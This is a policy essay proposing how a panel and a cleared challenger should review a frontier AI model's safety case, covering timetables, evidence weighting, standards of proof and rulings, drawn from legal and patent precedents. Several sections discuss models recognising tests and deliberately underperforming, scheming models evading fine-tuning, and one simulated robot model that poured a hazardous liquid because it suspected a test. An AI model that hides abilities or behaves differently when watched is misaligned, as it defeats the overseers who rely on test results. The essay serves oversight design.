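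The cleared challenger and the developer can then argue in a closed session, and the panel can publish a summary. The public can't contest how the panel read the secret evidence, so the summary should identify each claim that depends on it. METR's reviews of Anthropic similarly try to indicate where non-public evidence shaped a conclusion. When METR redacted its 2025 report on GPT-5, an OpenAI model, Lucas Sato listed the kinds of material it had removed, including details of a checklist of assurances and some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and added that none of the redactions had affected the conclusions. Readers still have to take that last statement on trust, but the list lets them ask about the material that was removed.

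British courts have used security-cleared lawyers for almost 30 years. In 1996 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Chahal v. United Kingdom* that a man facing deportation on secret national security evidence had no effective way to challenge it. Parliament responded in 1997 by creating special advocates, who see the secret evidence and argue in closed session for the person excluded from it. A 2013 law allowed closed sessions in a wider range of civil cases.

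Special advocates have exposed errors. In 2006 one who happened to act in two deportation cases noticed that the government had given inconsistent accounts of who had used a forged passport. If the cases had been assigned to different advocates, each would have seen only one account. This is a good argument for the permanent public office proposed earlier, which could compare a developer's claims about M with its claims about previous models.

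The best-known limit is that special advocates can't discuss the case with the excluded person after reading the secret evidence unless the court permits it. If the evidence places the person at a meeting in Paris, for example, the advocate can't ask whether they have an alibi. The government learns of any request for permission, so advocates rarely make one. Advocates have also complained of late disclosure and too little access to experts who could help them question the evidence.

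A cleared challenger would have the same difficulty. Suppose M's developer argues in closed session that an attack would fail because power stations' control systems reject commands without a digital signature. The challenger may not know enough about power stations to doubt this. An engineer at a power company may know that many older systems accept unsigned commands, but can't contest an assumption that the developer hasn't made public.

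In 2009 Britain's highest court addressed part of this problem in a case about control orders, which restricted terrorism suspects' movements and contacts. It ruled that suspects must learn enough about the allegations to give their special advocates effective instructions, even if the sources stay secret. Lawyers call a summary that tells them this much a "gist". For M, the gist could say that the safety case assumes control systems reject unsigned commands, without describing the attack. The panel should settle the gist's wording before the closed session, while the power company's engineers still have time to reply.

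## How long the review and hearing should last

Besides giving the engineers time to reply to the gist, an audit should set separate limits for the challenger's preparation, the sitting time (the hours the panel spends hearing both sides) and the panel's decision. If there is only one overall deadline, a developer that hands over its evidence late leaves less time for the challenger or the panel.

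### Two nuclear inquiries and a drug committee

Britain's public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station on the Suffolk coast, shows the danger of letting a hearing run without limits. It was the longest planning inquiry the country had ever held, according to Hansard (1986), the official record of Parliament. It sat for 340 days between January 1983 and March 1985 and received about 5,000 documents. According to Hansard, the inspector, Sir Frank Layfield, was still writing his report 14 months after the last sitting and expected it to run to more than 100 chapters. By the end of March 1986 the inquiry had cost about £3.2 million, on top of what the parties spent on their own cases.

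Even after all this time, the inquiry may have reached the wrong conclusion. The economist John Kay thinks it did, although he notes that it heard 195 witnesses and received over 4,000 letters of objection (Kay (2001), in *Meeting of closed minds*).

The examination of Sizewell C, the next power station on the site, had a legal limit of six months. Walberswick Parish Council's *Planning Inspectorate completes its work on Sizewell C* reports 4,204 documents, nearly as many as for Sizewell B, but only about a week of open hearings and 15 hearings on particular issues. Most of the argument took place in writing. The comparison isn't exact, because the Sizewell B inquiry also examined reactor safety and the economics of nuclear power in depth.

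The six-month limit covered only the examination, and the whole process took about 25 months from acceptance of the application to consent. The dates in the Planning Inspectorate's *The Sizewell C Project* (2022) show that almost ten months passed between acceptance and the start of the examination, and that the report took more than four months after the examination ended. The minister gave consent on 20 July 2022, nearly five months after the report, according to Designing Buildings' *Sizewell c*. A developer that planned its release around the six-month limit would badly underestimate the time needed.

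American drug advisory committees hold the shortest hearings. A committee of outside experts typically meets for one day, hears from the manufacturer, the Food and Drug Administration's staff and the public, and then votes on the agency's questions. One day can be enough because the staff have already spent months on the application and the members have read briefing papers. A safety-case hearing could be almost as short, but only if the challenger has had a comparable chance to prepare.

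### Patent examiners with less time

The best evidence that review time changes outcomes comes from the US Patent Office. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) used the fact that examiners get roughly 10 to 15% less time for each application when they are promoted to a higher pay grade. For inventions in artificial intelligence, the allowance falls from 45.1 hours at the lowest grade in the study to 23.4 at the highest.

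Frakes and Wasserman compared examiners with themselves earlier in their careers, using nearly 1.2 million applications and about 9,000 examiners. Comparing junior examiners with senior ones would be misleading, because people who win promotions may differ from those who don't. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical group, so the senior examiners weren't simply getting better inventions.

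Individual patent examiners granted a larger share of applications after each promotion. The grant rate at the highest grade was 18.6 percentage points above the rate at the lowest, or 10.3 points after adjusting for years of experience. The average grant rate across all applications was 68%.

After promotions, rejections for obviousness also made up a smaller share of the total. These are the examiners' slowest work, because they usually have to find several earlier documents and explain why a skilled person would have combined them. The extra patents seem to have been weaker. Among inventions whose owners also applied in Europe and Japan, patents granted by examiners on the highest grade were 7 percentage points less likely to be approved by both foreign offices than those granted by examiners on the lowest. Those offices spend more on each application, though their decisions are only a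 rough guide to whether an American patent is valid.

Weaker supervision is another possible explanation, besides lack of time. The last two promotions also let examiners sign off more of their own decisions, so some may have become less careful because nobody was checking. But grant rates rose after the earlier promotions too, which didn't formally change supervision. Rates also tended to fall again the longer an examiner stayed on the same grade, which is hard to explain if supervisors were gradually paying less attention.

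A patent examiner must grant an application unless they can give a reason to reject it, so running out of time favours the applicant. A safety case panel that applies the burden of proof should instead reject a case it hasn't had time to assess. But the challenger is in much the same position as the examiner, because the panel can't consider an objection that nobody has had time to find. The objections most likely to be missed are those that combine several documents, such as a transcript showing M recognising a test and a training record explaining how it learned to.

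The study is also about cutting a review of a few dozen hours in half, so it can't show whether a team that has spent three months on a safety case would find much in a fourth month.

Evidence about deadlines for drug approvals is more disputed. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved shortly before the Food and Drug Administration's deadlines later had more safety problems. The agency said it could not reproduce the figures. An FDA official objected in Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* that the vast majority of new drugs win approval at or just before the deadline. That leaves few drugs to compare them with, so a handful of mistakes in the data could change the result. Carpenter revised the analysis and still found a link, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety Risks*.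 This evidence is a reason to be wary of deadlines that force an answer, but it is too weak to show how much harm they do.

### How long AI reviews have taken

The most useful figure for planning comes from an outside review of a safety case that Google DeepMind published for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) report in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* that six people each spent about one day a week on it for three months, or about four person-months. That work covered a single round of criticism, with no reply from DeepMind and no follow-up review.

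An experienced team might be faster, since some of the six had never worked on a safety case and the project began with background reading. But the six worked mainly from published documents, and a challenger who also had raw transcripts, incident logs and staff to interview would have far more to do. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether a quicker review is possible and how many rounds a case needs.

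How long assessors have at OpenAI depends on their task. Thezvi reports that Apollo has six people there for four months and will write two reports. If all six work full time, that is 24 person-months, six times the effort of the DeepMind review. Transluce has six weeks, with a further assessment of about eight weeks planned for early 2027.

There is no standard period for outside testing before a release. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by an industry body whose members include the main AI developers, describes developers as choosing when to bring assessors in and how deeply to involve them. It also notes that reviews of a whole safety argument work best with enough time and repeated exchanges between reviewers and developer. A developer that brought reviewers in only a week before release would make this difficult.

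| Review | Time | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Sizewell B | 340 sitting days over 26 months, then more than 14 months of writing | Hearing and report |
| Sizewell C | About 25 months, including a six-month examination | Everything from acceptance to the minister's decision |
| US drug application | A target of 10 months in 2008; an advisory committee typically sits for one day | Staff review, outside advice and decision |
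| US patent application | 19 hours on average | One examiner's entire review |
| DeepMind's safety case | Six people, one day a week for three months | One round of outside criticism |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Four claims |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | OpenAI's alignment tests late in training |

### A timetable for M

Six reviewers working one day a week for 13 weeks put in 78 working days. The voluntary federal scheme described earlier gives the government up to 30 days with a model, which is about 21 working days. Doing the same amount of work in that time would take 78/21, or about 3.7, full-time reviewers.

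Even that assumes the reviewers can use the whole period. If the developer needs four working days to answer the objections, the hearing takes four, and the panel takes three to decide, only ten remain for the challenger's preparation. The same work would then need almost eight full-time reviewers. Finding eight suitable people for two weeks is difficult, and each would have to spend some of that time reading the safety case before they could find flaws in it.

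The example notice for M is more generous. Ignoring public holidays, its dates allow roughly the following:

| Stage | Dates | Working days |
|---|---|---|
| The challenger prepares written objections | 1 July to 5 August | 25 |
| The developer answers | 6 to 19 August | 10 |
| The panel hears both sides | From 20 August | 4 |
| The panel decides | By the end of August at the earliest | About 4 |

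Slightly more than three full-time reviewers could do 78 days' work in the first stage. Four days is tight for the decision, but the notice only rules out a decision before 1 September, so the panel can take another week without breaking any promise.

The challenger should sometimes finish before the 25 days are up. Barrett and colleagues found serious gaps in DeepMind's case very early, and they point out that a team in close contact with the developer could have rejected the case then and asked for the missing material. For M, the challenger could report after five days on whether the case is complete enough to review. If the case doesn't define the harm it is supposed to rule out, for instance, the panel should send it back and restart the timetable once the developer has fixed it. Three reviewers would then have spent a total of 15 working days on the case instead of 78.

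### Dividing the hours

The length of the hearing should depend on how many claims are in dispute. Suppose the developer and challenger compare their positions in writing and find that they disagree about eight claims in M's safety case. The panel allows three hours for each claim: one for the developer, one for the challenger and one for its own questions. The hearing then takes 24 hours, or four six-hour days. If the two sides settle two of the claims beforehand, it is a day shorter. At the same rate, 340 six-hour days would be enough for 680 disputed claims.

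Each side should be free to divide its eight hours as it likes. The challenger might need two hours on whether M held back in tests and only 20 minutes on whether 50 attacks were enough. International arbitrators often keep time with a "chess clock", which uses up a side's time only while that side is speaking or questioning a witness. If a witness gives long, evasive answers to use up the other side's time, the chair should deduct that time from the side that called the witness.

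The challenger should get more time to prepare than the developer, even though both get equal hours at the hearing. The developer may have spent a year building M and months writing the safety case, while the challenger first sees the evidence on 1 July. The challenger therefore needs most of the period before the hearing, and the developer needs only enough time to answer objections it hasn't met before.

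Equal time can also favour a side that makes many weak points, because an opponent may need ten minutes to correct an error that took one minute to state. Requiring written arguments in advance helps, since the panel can then ask about the points that matter and ignore the rest.

### Extensions and late evidence

Only the panel's chair should be able to extend a deadline. If the developer could, it might postpone the hearing to a week when the challenger's best expert is away. If the challenger could, it might delay the release indefinitely without proving a flaw. A side that wants more time should ask in writing and say how it would use the time. Needing five days to rerun the tests with better tools is a good reason, but a general wish to read more isn't. The chair should publish each decision with the final ruling, leaving out anything secret.

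Late evidence needs a stricter rule. Suppose the challenger's objections are due on 5 August and the developer hands over 800 new transcripts on 3 August. The challenger can't read them all in time, so the developer would gain by being late if the deadline stayed the same. Stopping the clock would instead delay the developer's release. Four reviewers who can each read 40 transcripts a day would need five working days, so the chair would stop the clock for at least that long. The Food and Drug Administration can similarly extend its own review deadline by three months if a company makes a major amendment to its application.

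The challenger may raise objections late too, sometimes to catch the developer unprepared at the hearing. The developer should then get time to answer, and the challenger should have to explain the delay. A court can refuse to hear late evidence, but a safety panel should be very reluctant to do so, because it shouldn't approve M despite a known danger just because the danger was reported late. If the challenger delayed deliberately, a better penalty is to reduce its fee or remaining speaking time.

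If time runs out while a material objection is still open, M stays unreleased until the panel rules, because the burden of proof is on the developer. This gives the developer a reason to cooperate, but it also lets a slow panel delay a safe model for months. An overdue panel should therefore have to state publicly which question is unresolved and when it expects to answer it, and the regulator should be able to replace members who repeatedly miss deadlines.

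### Delay against a rushed approval

Each week of review delays M's benefits. Suppose those benefits are worth $10 million a week to the public. A three-week extension would then cost $30 million. If M caused a catastrophe that killed 1,000 people, and a regulator valued each life at $10 million, the harm would be $10 billion. The extension is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of that catastrophe by more than 0.3 percentage points.

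If M's safety case is right, no extension could achieve this, because the risk is already below one in ten million a year. The extra time is useful only if the case might be badly wrong. Suppose the panel thinks there is a 10% chance that it is. Suppose also that, if the case is wrong, M has a 10% chance of causing the catastrophe, and three more weeks of review would uncover half of such errors. The extension then cuts the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which is worth $50 million. If the panel sees only a 5% chance that the case is wrong, the benefit falls to $25 million and the panel should end the review. These figures are invented and nobody could estimate the real ones precisely, but the calculation shows why the panel should ask what an extension is likely to uncover. It leaves out benefits and harms that are hard to price. For example, M might help defenders find security holes, so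 delaying it could be dangerous.

Patent scholars have had the same argument. Mark Lemley suggested in 2001 that giving examiners more time might not be worth the cost, because only a small fraction of patents end up in court, where judges can cancel the bad ones. Frakes and Wasserman calculated that if every examiner had as much time as the lowest-grade examiners get, the savings on lawsuits would more than cover the extra pay. Even if Lemley is right about patents, his argument is weaker for frontier AI, because courts can't undo a catastrophe.

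Not every model needs the longest review. *What Litigators Can Teach the Patent Office About Pharmaceutical Patents* (2022) opposes simply giving examiners more time for important drug patents and recommends a separate, more intensive process for those applications. *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2023) still presents evidence that points to a shortage of time, with examiners granting low-quality patents on secondary features of drugs.

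An audit can use both ideas by sorting cases first. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that confirming selected results may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold, while a model near one may also need independent tests. A small team might finish the simpler kind of audit in two weeks. M's case belongs in the longer process because its evidence about power stations is thin. The challenger or regulator should do the sorting, because the developer would have a reason to call every model routine.

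### When the model changes before the review ends

The review and hearing for M take two months. If the developer updates M every four weeks, the panel will rule on a version that the developer has since updated twice. The simplest answer is to freeze M during the review. This is reasonable before a first release, but it doesn't work for a model already in use, whose developer may need to fix faults every week.

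A standing review suits that situation better. The same auditor and challenger stay in place, keep their access and check each update against the claims it affects. Suppose a full review takes 78 working days and checking an update takes ten. One full review and 12 updates would then take 198 working days in a year, whereas 13 full reviews would take 1,014. Checking an update is quicker because the reviewers don't have to learn the system again. But reviewers who work with one developer for years may come to think like its staff, so the regulator should replace some of them regularly.

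Small updates can also add up. If each one raises M's success rate at attacking the simulated control system by a tenth of its previous value, no single update looks alarming, but after 12 updates the rate has more than tripled. The reviewers should therefore compare each new version with the last one that had a full review, as well as with the version just before it.

Some changes should reopen the case before its expiry date, including any that takes M outside its stated scope. Barrett and colleagues want a safety case to specify in advance what observed behaviour would invalidate it. They give a good reason not to rely on a fixed testing interval. DeepMind's case depended on the model lacking abilities such as awareness of its own situation, but the developer is trying to improve some of those abilities because they also make a product more useful. For M, one successful break-in would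 be an obvious trigger. The panel would then rehear only the claims that depend on M's inability, and not, for example, a claim about the security of the building where its weights are stored.

Provisional approval is useful when a release has real benefits and the remaining doubts would take months to resolve. The panel could let M serve 10,000 vetted users for 60 days, without access to industrial control systems, while the challenger finishes its tests. Approval would end on day 60 unless the panel renewed it, so the burden of proof would stay on the developer.

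This works only if the developer can withdraw M, so a panel should never provisionally approve releasing the weights. The limits also have to address the risk still in doubt. A cap on users does little if the concern is that M might sabotage its developer, because that risk comes mainly from internal use.

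## Weighing the evidence and giving the decision

Whether the panel approves M depends on four choices that are easy to confuse. Admissibility is whether the panel considers a piece of evidence at all, and weight is how much that evidence should change the panel's mind. The burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The standard of proof is how confident the panel must be before it accepts a claim.

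A panel can be lenient about which evidence it considers and still be strict about how much weight that evidence gets and how confident it must be to approve. Suppose an engineer sends an anonymous note saying that the simulated control system was too easy to defend. The panel can read the note, give it little weight because nobody can question the writer, and still reject M because the developer's evidence leaves the panel only 70% confident when the standard is 80%.

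The weight of a piece of evidence is also different from the panel's final confidence. In their 2025 paper on confidence in safety cases, Barrett and colleagues recommend comparing confidence before and after the evidence arrives. If a panel was 90% confident before it saw a test result and 91% confident afterwards, the test added very little, even though the panel's final confidence is high.

### Excluding weak evidence or discounting it

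American federal courts exclude some weak evidence. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told trial judges to screen scientific experts before a jury hears them. A judge might ask whether anyone has tested the expert's method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong answers and whether the field accepts it.

The current text of *Rule 702. Testimony by Expert Witnesses* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces) requires the side that calls an expert to show it is more likely than not that the testimony will help, has enough facts behind it, comes from reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that the drafters added "more likely than not" to the rule in 2023 because many courts had been treating these requirements as questions of weight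 rather than admissibility.

Excluding evidence makes most sense when a judge can protect a lay jury from an impressive but unreliable witness. A safety panel has no separate jury, so its members would have to read a report to decide whether to ignore it. They should also be better than jurors at spotting a poor method.

Exclusion also throws away information. Suppose five independent tests each have a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favour of safety. Each would be weak evidence alone, but together they have a ratio of 7.6 and would raise a panel's confidence from 60% to 92%. A strict rule would probably hurt the challenger more, because the first signs of a hidden problem are often fragments, such as one odd transcript or a remark by a tester.

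An expert panel should therefore admit nearly all evidence and use the Rule 702 requirements to decide how much to discount each item. Experts can be swayed too, so the ruling should state how much weight the panel gave each important item and why. The panel should give no weight to a test result until the side relying on it has identified the model version tested and the method used, and has given the other side time to respond.

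### Five kinds of evidence

The rules below are a design proposal.

| Evidence | Give it more weight when | Give it less weight when |
|---|---|---|
| Tests run by the developer | The developer registered them in advance and outsiders have rerun a sample | The developer chose an easy set-up or can't supply transcripts |
| Outside replications | The outside team built its own tools and set-up | It reused the developer's simulator |
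| Expert judgement | The expert gives a range and has made similar predictions that people could check | The expert claims certainty or can't say what would change their mind |
| Statements by staff | The speaker saw the events and answers questions | The speaker is repeating what a colleague said |
| Output of AI systems | Someone can explain the system, and people have checked a random sample | The only support is that the system gave the same answer repeatedly |

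A replication is more useful when it could be wrong for different reasons from the original. If an outside team repeats the 50 attacks on the developer's simulator and also sees no break-in, the 100 failed attacks rule out a success rate above about 3% instead of 6%. But if the simulator is unrealistic, both sets of attacks share that flaw. Ten attacks on a copy of a real power station's system might deserve more weight than the second 50.

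Expert judgement needs particular care because much of a safety case consists of forecasts. The committee's note on the 2023 change to Rule 702, which JD Supra quotes, advises forensic experts not to claim complete certainty if their method is subjective. An engineer who says no attacker could adapt M within a year should likewise give a probability and say how often similar forecasts have been wrong.

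A staff member's statement deserves more weight if it goes against their own interest. An attestation makes someone accountable for a fact, but the panel still has to ask how that person knows it.

AI systems now grade many safety tests, and the panel can't question them as it would a witness. Furman's committee has been drafting Federal Rule of Evidence 707, which would cover AI output that a party offers without an expert. The revised draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system produced the evidence reliably, and would require notice to the other side. The committee did not advance the draft in May 2026, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any such rule was more than three years from taking effect.

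A safety panel can adopt both requirements now and also have people check a sample of the transcripts that an AI grader has read. Suppose the grader reads 10,000 transcripts and reports no sabotage. If people read a random 300 of them and also find none, they can conclude with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of the transcripts contain sabotage. The grader could still have missed up to about 100 cases.

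In one example of AI judgement, Barrett and colleagues had 50 copies of a small OpenAI model, each playing an expert such as an economist or policy analyst, estimate probabilities over several rounds. On 100 forecasting questions, the method was better calibrated than the human forecasts they compared it with. They then applied it to eight defeaters in a cyberattack safety case. It gave seven of them a probability of holding between 62% and 73%, and gave the eighth, that models scheme and bypass fine-tuning, 19%.

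Repeated runs differed by only a few percentage points, so the method is repeatable. But 50 copies of one model share the same training and can all make the same mistake. A panel should count their results as closer to one piece of evidence than to 50.

### Models that recognise tests

M may behave differently when it recognises a test, so the panel has to decide how much M's test results reveal about its behaviour in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Each model's score was how often it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of the three companies with closed models did better than that company's older ones, so later models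 may do better still.

These figures measure what models can do when asked, but not how often a model considers the question unprompted or whether it then changes its behaviour. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence on both points. Anthropic looked inside one of its models and found signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems in a coding benchmark and 16% of tests of destructive coding, against under 1% of real conversations. OpenAI and Apollo found that covert misbehaviour rose when they suppressed a model's reasoning about being tested, and fell when they introduced such reasoning. That experiment matters most for a panel because it suggests that recognising a test can cause a model to behave better.

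*SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which models control simulated robots, gives a more mixed picture of how suspecting a test affects behaviour. Where the models' reasoning was visible, they suspected a test in 19% of hazardous tasks that needed a single response and 6% of those that needed continuing control. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. But suspicion did not seem to change outcomes systematically. In one episode, a model suspected it was in a simulation, decided that the testers probably wanted it to pour a hazardous liquid, and poured it.

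The size of the discount depends on how often M recognises tests. Suppose M recognises a fraction *r* of the simulated attacks and always fails those on purpose. If its real success rate is *p*, it succeeds in only *p*(1 − *r*) of the attempts. The 50 failures then rule out only values of *p* above 5.8%/(1 − *r*). If *r* is 26%, this limit rises from about 6% to 8%. If *r* is 80%, it rises to 29%, and if M recognises every attack, the failures provide no evidence about its ability.

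Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that an average score, however many attempts it covers, can't show whether a model behaves differently in tests and in real use. For example, one model might never misbehave in tests but always misbehave in real use, while another misbehaves half the time in both. Averaged over equal numbers of test and real-use attempts, both models have a misbehaviour rate of 50%.

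Vishwarupe and colleagues instead want auditors to run the same task in a setting that looks like a test and in one that looks like ordinary use. They then sort safety claims by what survives:

- **Preserved.** M broke into a simulator once, so it can do so under those conditions.
- **Weakened.** M's failure rate in tests is only a rough guide to its failure rate in use.
- **Withdrawn.** The evidence indicates that a claim about real use is false even though M passed the test. In their invented example, a model schemes in 5% of tests and the developer claims a rate of at most 10% in use. If being in a test lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the real rate is 25%.
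- **Undetermined.** Nobody can estimate the difference between tests and use, so the panel treats the claim as weakened until someone can.

The developer's claim about M and power stations would probably remain undetermined, because nobody can let M attack a real power station and a realistic imitation is hard to build. The developer has the burden of proof, so the claim would then fail unless other evidence supports it.

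### When testers fail to find an ability

Even when a model isn't deliberately underperforming, testers can underestimate it if their elicitation is poor, meaning they fail to bring out everything it can do. In *EvalDetectBench*, for example, questions that worked well on one model sometimes did little better than chance on another, and choosing questions separately for each model raised scores by up to 0.08. An auditor who used one fixed set of questions would have underestimated some of the models.

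Lack of time makes this worse. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio agreed to five working days with OpenAI's Astra model before its public release and got four, so it reduced the scope of its assessment. According to a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 working days. If SecureBio had found no dangerous ability in those four days, a panel should have given that result much less weight than the same result after a month.

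The panel can ask the testers to show that they could have found the ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform well only when a prompt contained a password. A few good demonstrations of the task were often enough to restore the full ability without the password. M's testers could try to recover an ability that someone else had hidden in a copy of M. If they can't, their failure to find the ability in M itself deserves little weight. Success is less conclusive, because a planted ability may be easier to recover than one that arises in training.

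### Where to set the approval bar

The right standard of proof depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose releasing M brings a benefit *B* if M is safe and a loss *L* if it is unsafe, and rejecting M brings neither. If the panel thinks there is a probability *p* that M is unsafe, the average value of releasing it is (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*. This is positive only when

*p* < *B*/(*B* + *L*).

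If *L* is 99 times *B*, the panel should approve M only when it thinks the chance that M is unsafe is below 1%. By the same reasoning, the maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to suffer implies that a court should be about 91% sure of guilt before it convicts.

The formula is easy to misuse, for example by treating "unsafe" as a single level of risk. M's safety case puts the annual chance of a catastrophe below one in ten million. If the true chance is one in a million, the case is wrong, but with a catastrophe valued at $10 billion, the expected loss is only $10,000 a year. If the true chance is 10%, the expected loss is $1 billion a year. The panel can't use one value of *L* for both, so it has to consider how badly wrong the case might be.

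The benefit is also smaller when the developer can try again. If M's benefits are worth $10 million a week and a rejection keeps M off the market for a year, *B* is $520 million. The panel could then tolerate a 34% chance that M is unsafe, given an expected loss of $1 billion. If the developer can return with a better case in ten weeks, *B* is $100 million and the limit falls to 9%.

Often nobody can estimate *L*. If it includes human extinction, some people would set it so high that no model could pass. The probability *p* is just as uncertain, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. Suppose the panel can say only that *L* is between 9 and 999 times *B*, which puts the bar somewhere between 0.1% and 10%. If the members' estimates of *p* run from 0.5% to 5%, they all fall within that range, so the formula doesn't settle the case.

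The developer would then lose, because it bears the burden of proof. That is reasonable if the doubt is about M, which the developer can test further. It is less fair if the doubt is about *L*, because testing M can't settle how much a society should fear a catastrophe. This is another reason for a public authority to set the threshold before the hearing, even if the choice has to be somewhat arbitrary.

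### Confidence in a whole safety case

Barrett and colleagues separate the claim in a safety case from confidence in the argument for it. They compare this to a forecaster who predicts sun and is wrong one time in 20. The claim is that it will be sunny, and confidence in the forecast is 95%.

For M, the chance that the argument is wrong matters far more than the risk figure it gives. Suppose a panel is 80% confident in the case for an annual risk of one in ten million, and thinks the risk would be one in a thousand if the case were wrong. The overall annual risk is then about one in 5,000, or 2,000 times the claimed figure.

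Barrett and colleagues tested whether anyone could calculate such confidence, using a small part of a cyberattack safety case. This part claimed that the developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. They gave each of the argument's seven elements an invented confidence level between 60% and 90%. Multiplying these levels, as if the elements were independent, gave about 17% confidence overall. A more cautious method adds up the doubts about each element, which came to more than 100% and left no confidence at all. To reach 95% overall, the panel would need about 99.3% confidence in every element.

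Few people would trust such figures in a real decision. Barrett and colleagues cite a study in which 13 of 19 safety practitioners had negative views of numerical confidence methods and only one had a positive view. A more careful safety case can also score worse, because each extra claim it states adds another doubt. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who created the method, recommend it mainly for comparing versions of an argument, and Barrett and colleagues agree.

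Under the method's simpler rule, which a panel can apply without numbers, an unresolved defeater leaves the claim it attacks unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it. If nobody has settled whether M held back, then the claim that M cannot break in is unsupported, and so is the top claim. The panel can still accept a minor remaining doubt if it states the risk and explains why it is tolerable, because otherwise any trivial doubt would block a release.

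Some people conclude that developers are unlikely ever to reach high assurance for very capable models. Suppose the panel initially thinks there is a 20% chance that such a model is secretly pursuing its own goals, and the maximum acceptable chance is 1%. The evidence then needs a likelihood ratio of about 25. If a safe model always passes a certain kind of test and a scheming one passes half the time, passing five independent tests of that kind would be enough. But a scheming model that recognises one test will probably recognise all five, so the tests aren't independent. High assurance would also require the developer to stop the most capable governments from stealing the model. A developer that waited for high assurance when others did not might fall behind less careful rivals.

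There are several partial replies. Independent safeguards can raise confidence quickly. Seven elements at 90% each give only 48% overall, but a second, independent argument of the same strength for each would raise the total to 93%. Barrett and colleagues suggest exploring arguments with this structure. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, quoted by NPR, thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current AIs don't game their tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals, so initial concern may be lower for today's models.

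A panel can be useful even if it rejects every safety case, because its rulings show exactly where the evidence falls short. But if every honest ruling on a powerful model would be a rejection, competing developers will stop asking for rulings or look for a more lenient panel, unless the law binds all of them.

### When evidence is missing

An adverse inference is a conclusion that missing evidence would have hurt the side that failed to produce it. In the 1722 English case *Armory v. Delamirie*, a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith didn't produce them, so the judge told the jury to value them as the finest stones that would fit the setting.

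How harshly an auditor judges missing evidence should depend on why it is missing. Suppose the register lists 50 attacks, but the developer supplies only 40 transcripts, all of failed attacks.

- If the developer lost ten transcripts by accident, the panel should ignore those attempts. The remaining 40 failures rule out a success rate above about 7%.
- If the developer refuses to supply them without a good reason, the panel should assume that M broke in ten times, which is a success rate of 20%.
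- If the developer fears that they would help attackers, the panel's chair can read them in private, and no inference is needed.

American federal courts are more cautious about lost electronic records. A judge may tell a jury to presume that the records were unfavourable only after finding that the party that lost them meant to deprive its opponent of them. A safety panel should be able to withdraw credit for a missing test without proof of intent, because the developer keeps the records and bears the burden of proof. But the panel should assume that the result was unfavourable only if the developer refused to provide it or there are clear signs of concealment.

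The rule should apply to the challenger as well. If the challenger reran the attacks and won't disclose the results, the panel should assume that M failed to break in again.

### Cross-examination and experts testifying together

In cross-examination, one side questions the other's witness. It works well for disputes about who knew something, what they did and when. The challenger might ask M's head of testing why the team abandoned the test with better tools, and follow up if the answer doesn't match an email.

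Cross-examination is less useful for technical disagreements, because the experts never speak to each other. Australian courts developed another method, which English courts also use. The experts meet before the hearing and list what they agree and disagree about. They then give evidence together (often called "hot-tubbing"), while the judge leads a discussion and lets them question one another.

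For M, the developer's and challenger's experts might agree that M recognises some tests but disagree about whether the share is 20% or 80%. Their upper limits on M's success rate would then be about 7% and 29%, using the earlier formula. The panel would know to focus on how to measure that share, and could order a test.

In joint testimony, a confident expert can dominate a more careful one, and experts from the same small field may share an assumption that none of them questions. Bloomfield told NPR that people with enough expertise to evaluate AI will probably have crossed paths in their careers. The panel should therefore let the challenger cross-examine witnesses about facts first, and then hear the experts together, including one from outside AI, such as a power station engineer.

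### The ruling

A bare "approved" or "rejected" would hide most of what the panel learned. The panel should rule on each claim and print the developer's wording beside whatever survives, as Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend. A shortened ruling on M might look like this:

| The developer's claim | Ruling | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Experts have identified the routes to a catastrophe | Weakened | They identified routes through control systems but did not consider tricking employees |
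| M can't break into a control system without expert help | Undetermined | M failed 35 valid attacks on one simulator and may have held back |
| M will still be unable to do so after a year of better tools | Rejected | Nobody completed a test with better tools |
| The developer can withdraw online access within a day | Accepted | It did so in two unannounced drills |

If the panel votes only on each claim separately, it can approve a case that every member thinks fails. Suppose M's case needs three claims to be true, and each of the three panel members rejects a different one. Every claim then passes by two votes to one. The panel should therefore also vote on the top claim, and approve M only if that vote and the votes on every necessary claim are favourable.

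The panel should give reasons that let a reader check its work. Barrett and colleagues describe a "sentencing statement" in which an evaluator explains why a judgement is sound, which doubts they explored, what evidence could have disproved the claim and how they dealt with their own biases. They also recommend stating the chance of harm rather than the chance of safety, because people take more risks when told that something is 90% safe than when told that it has a 10% chance of causing harm.

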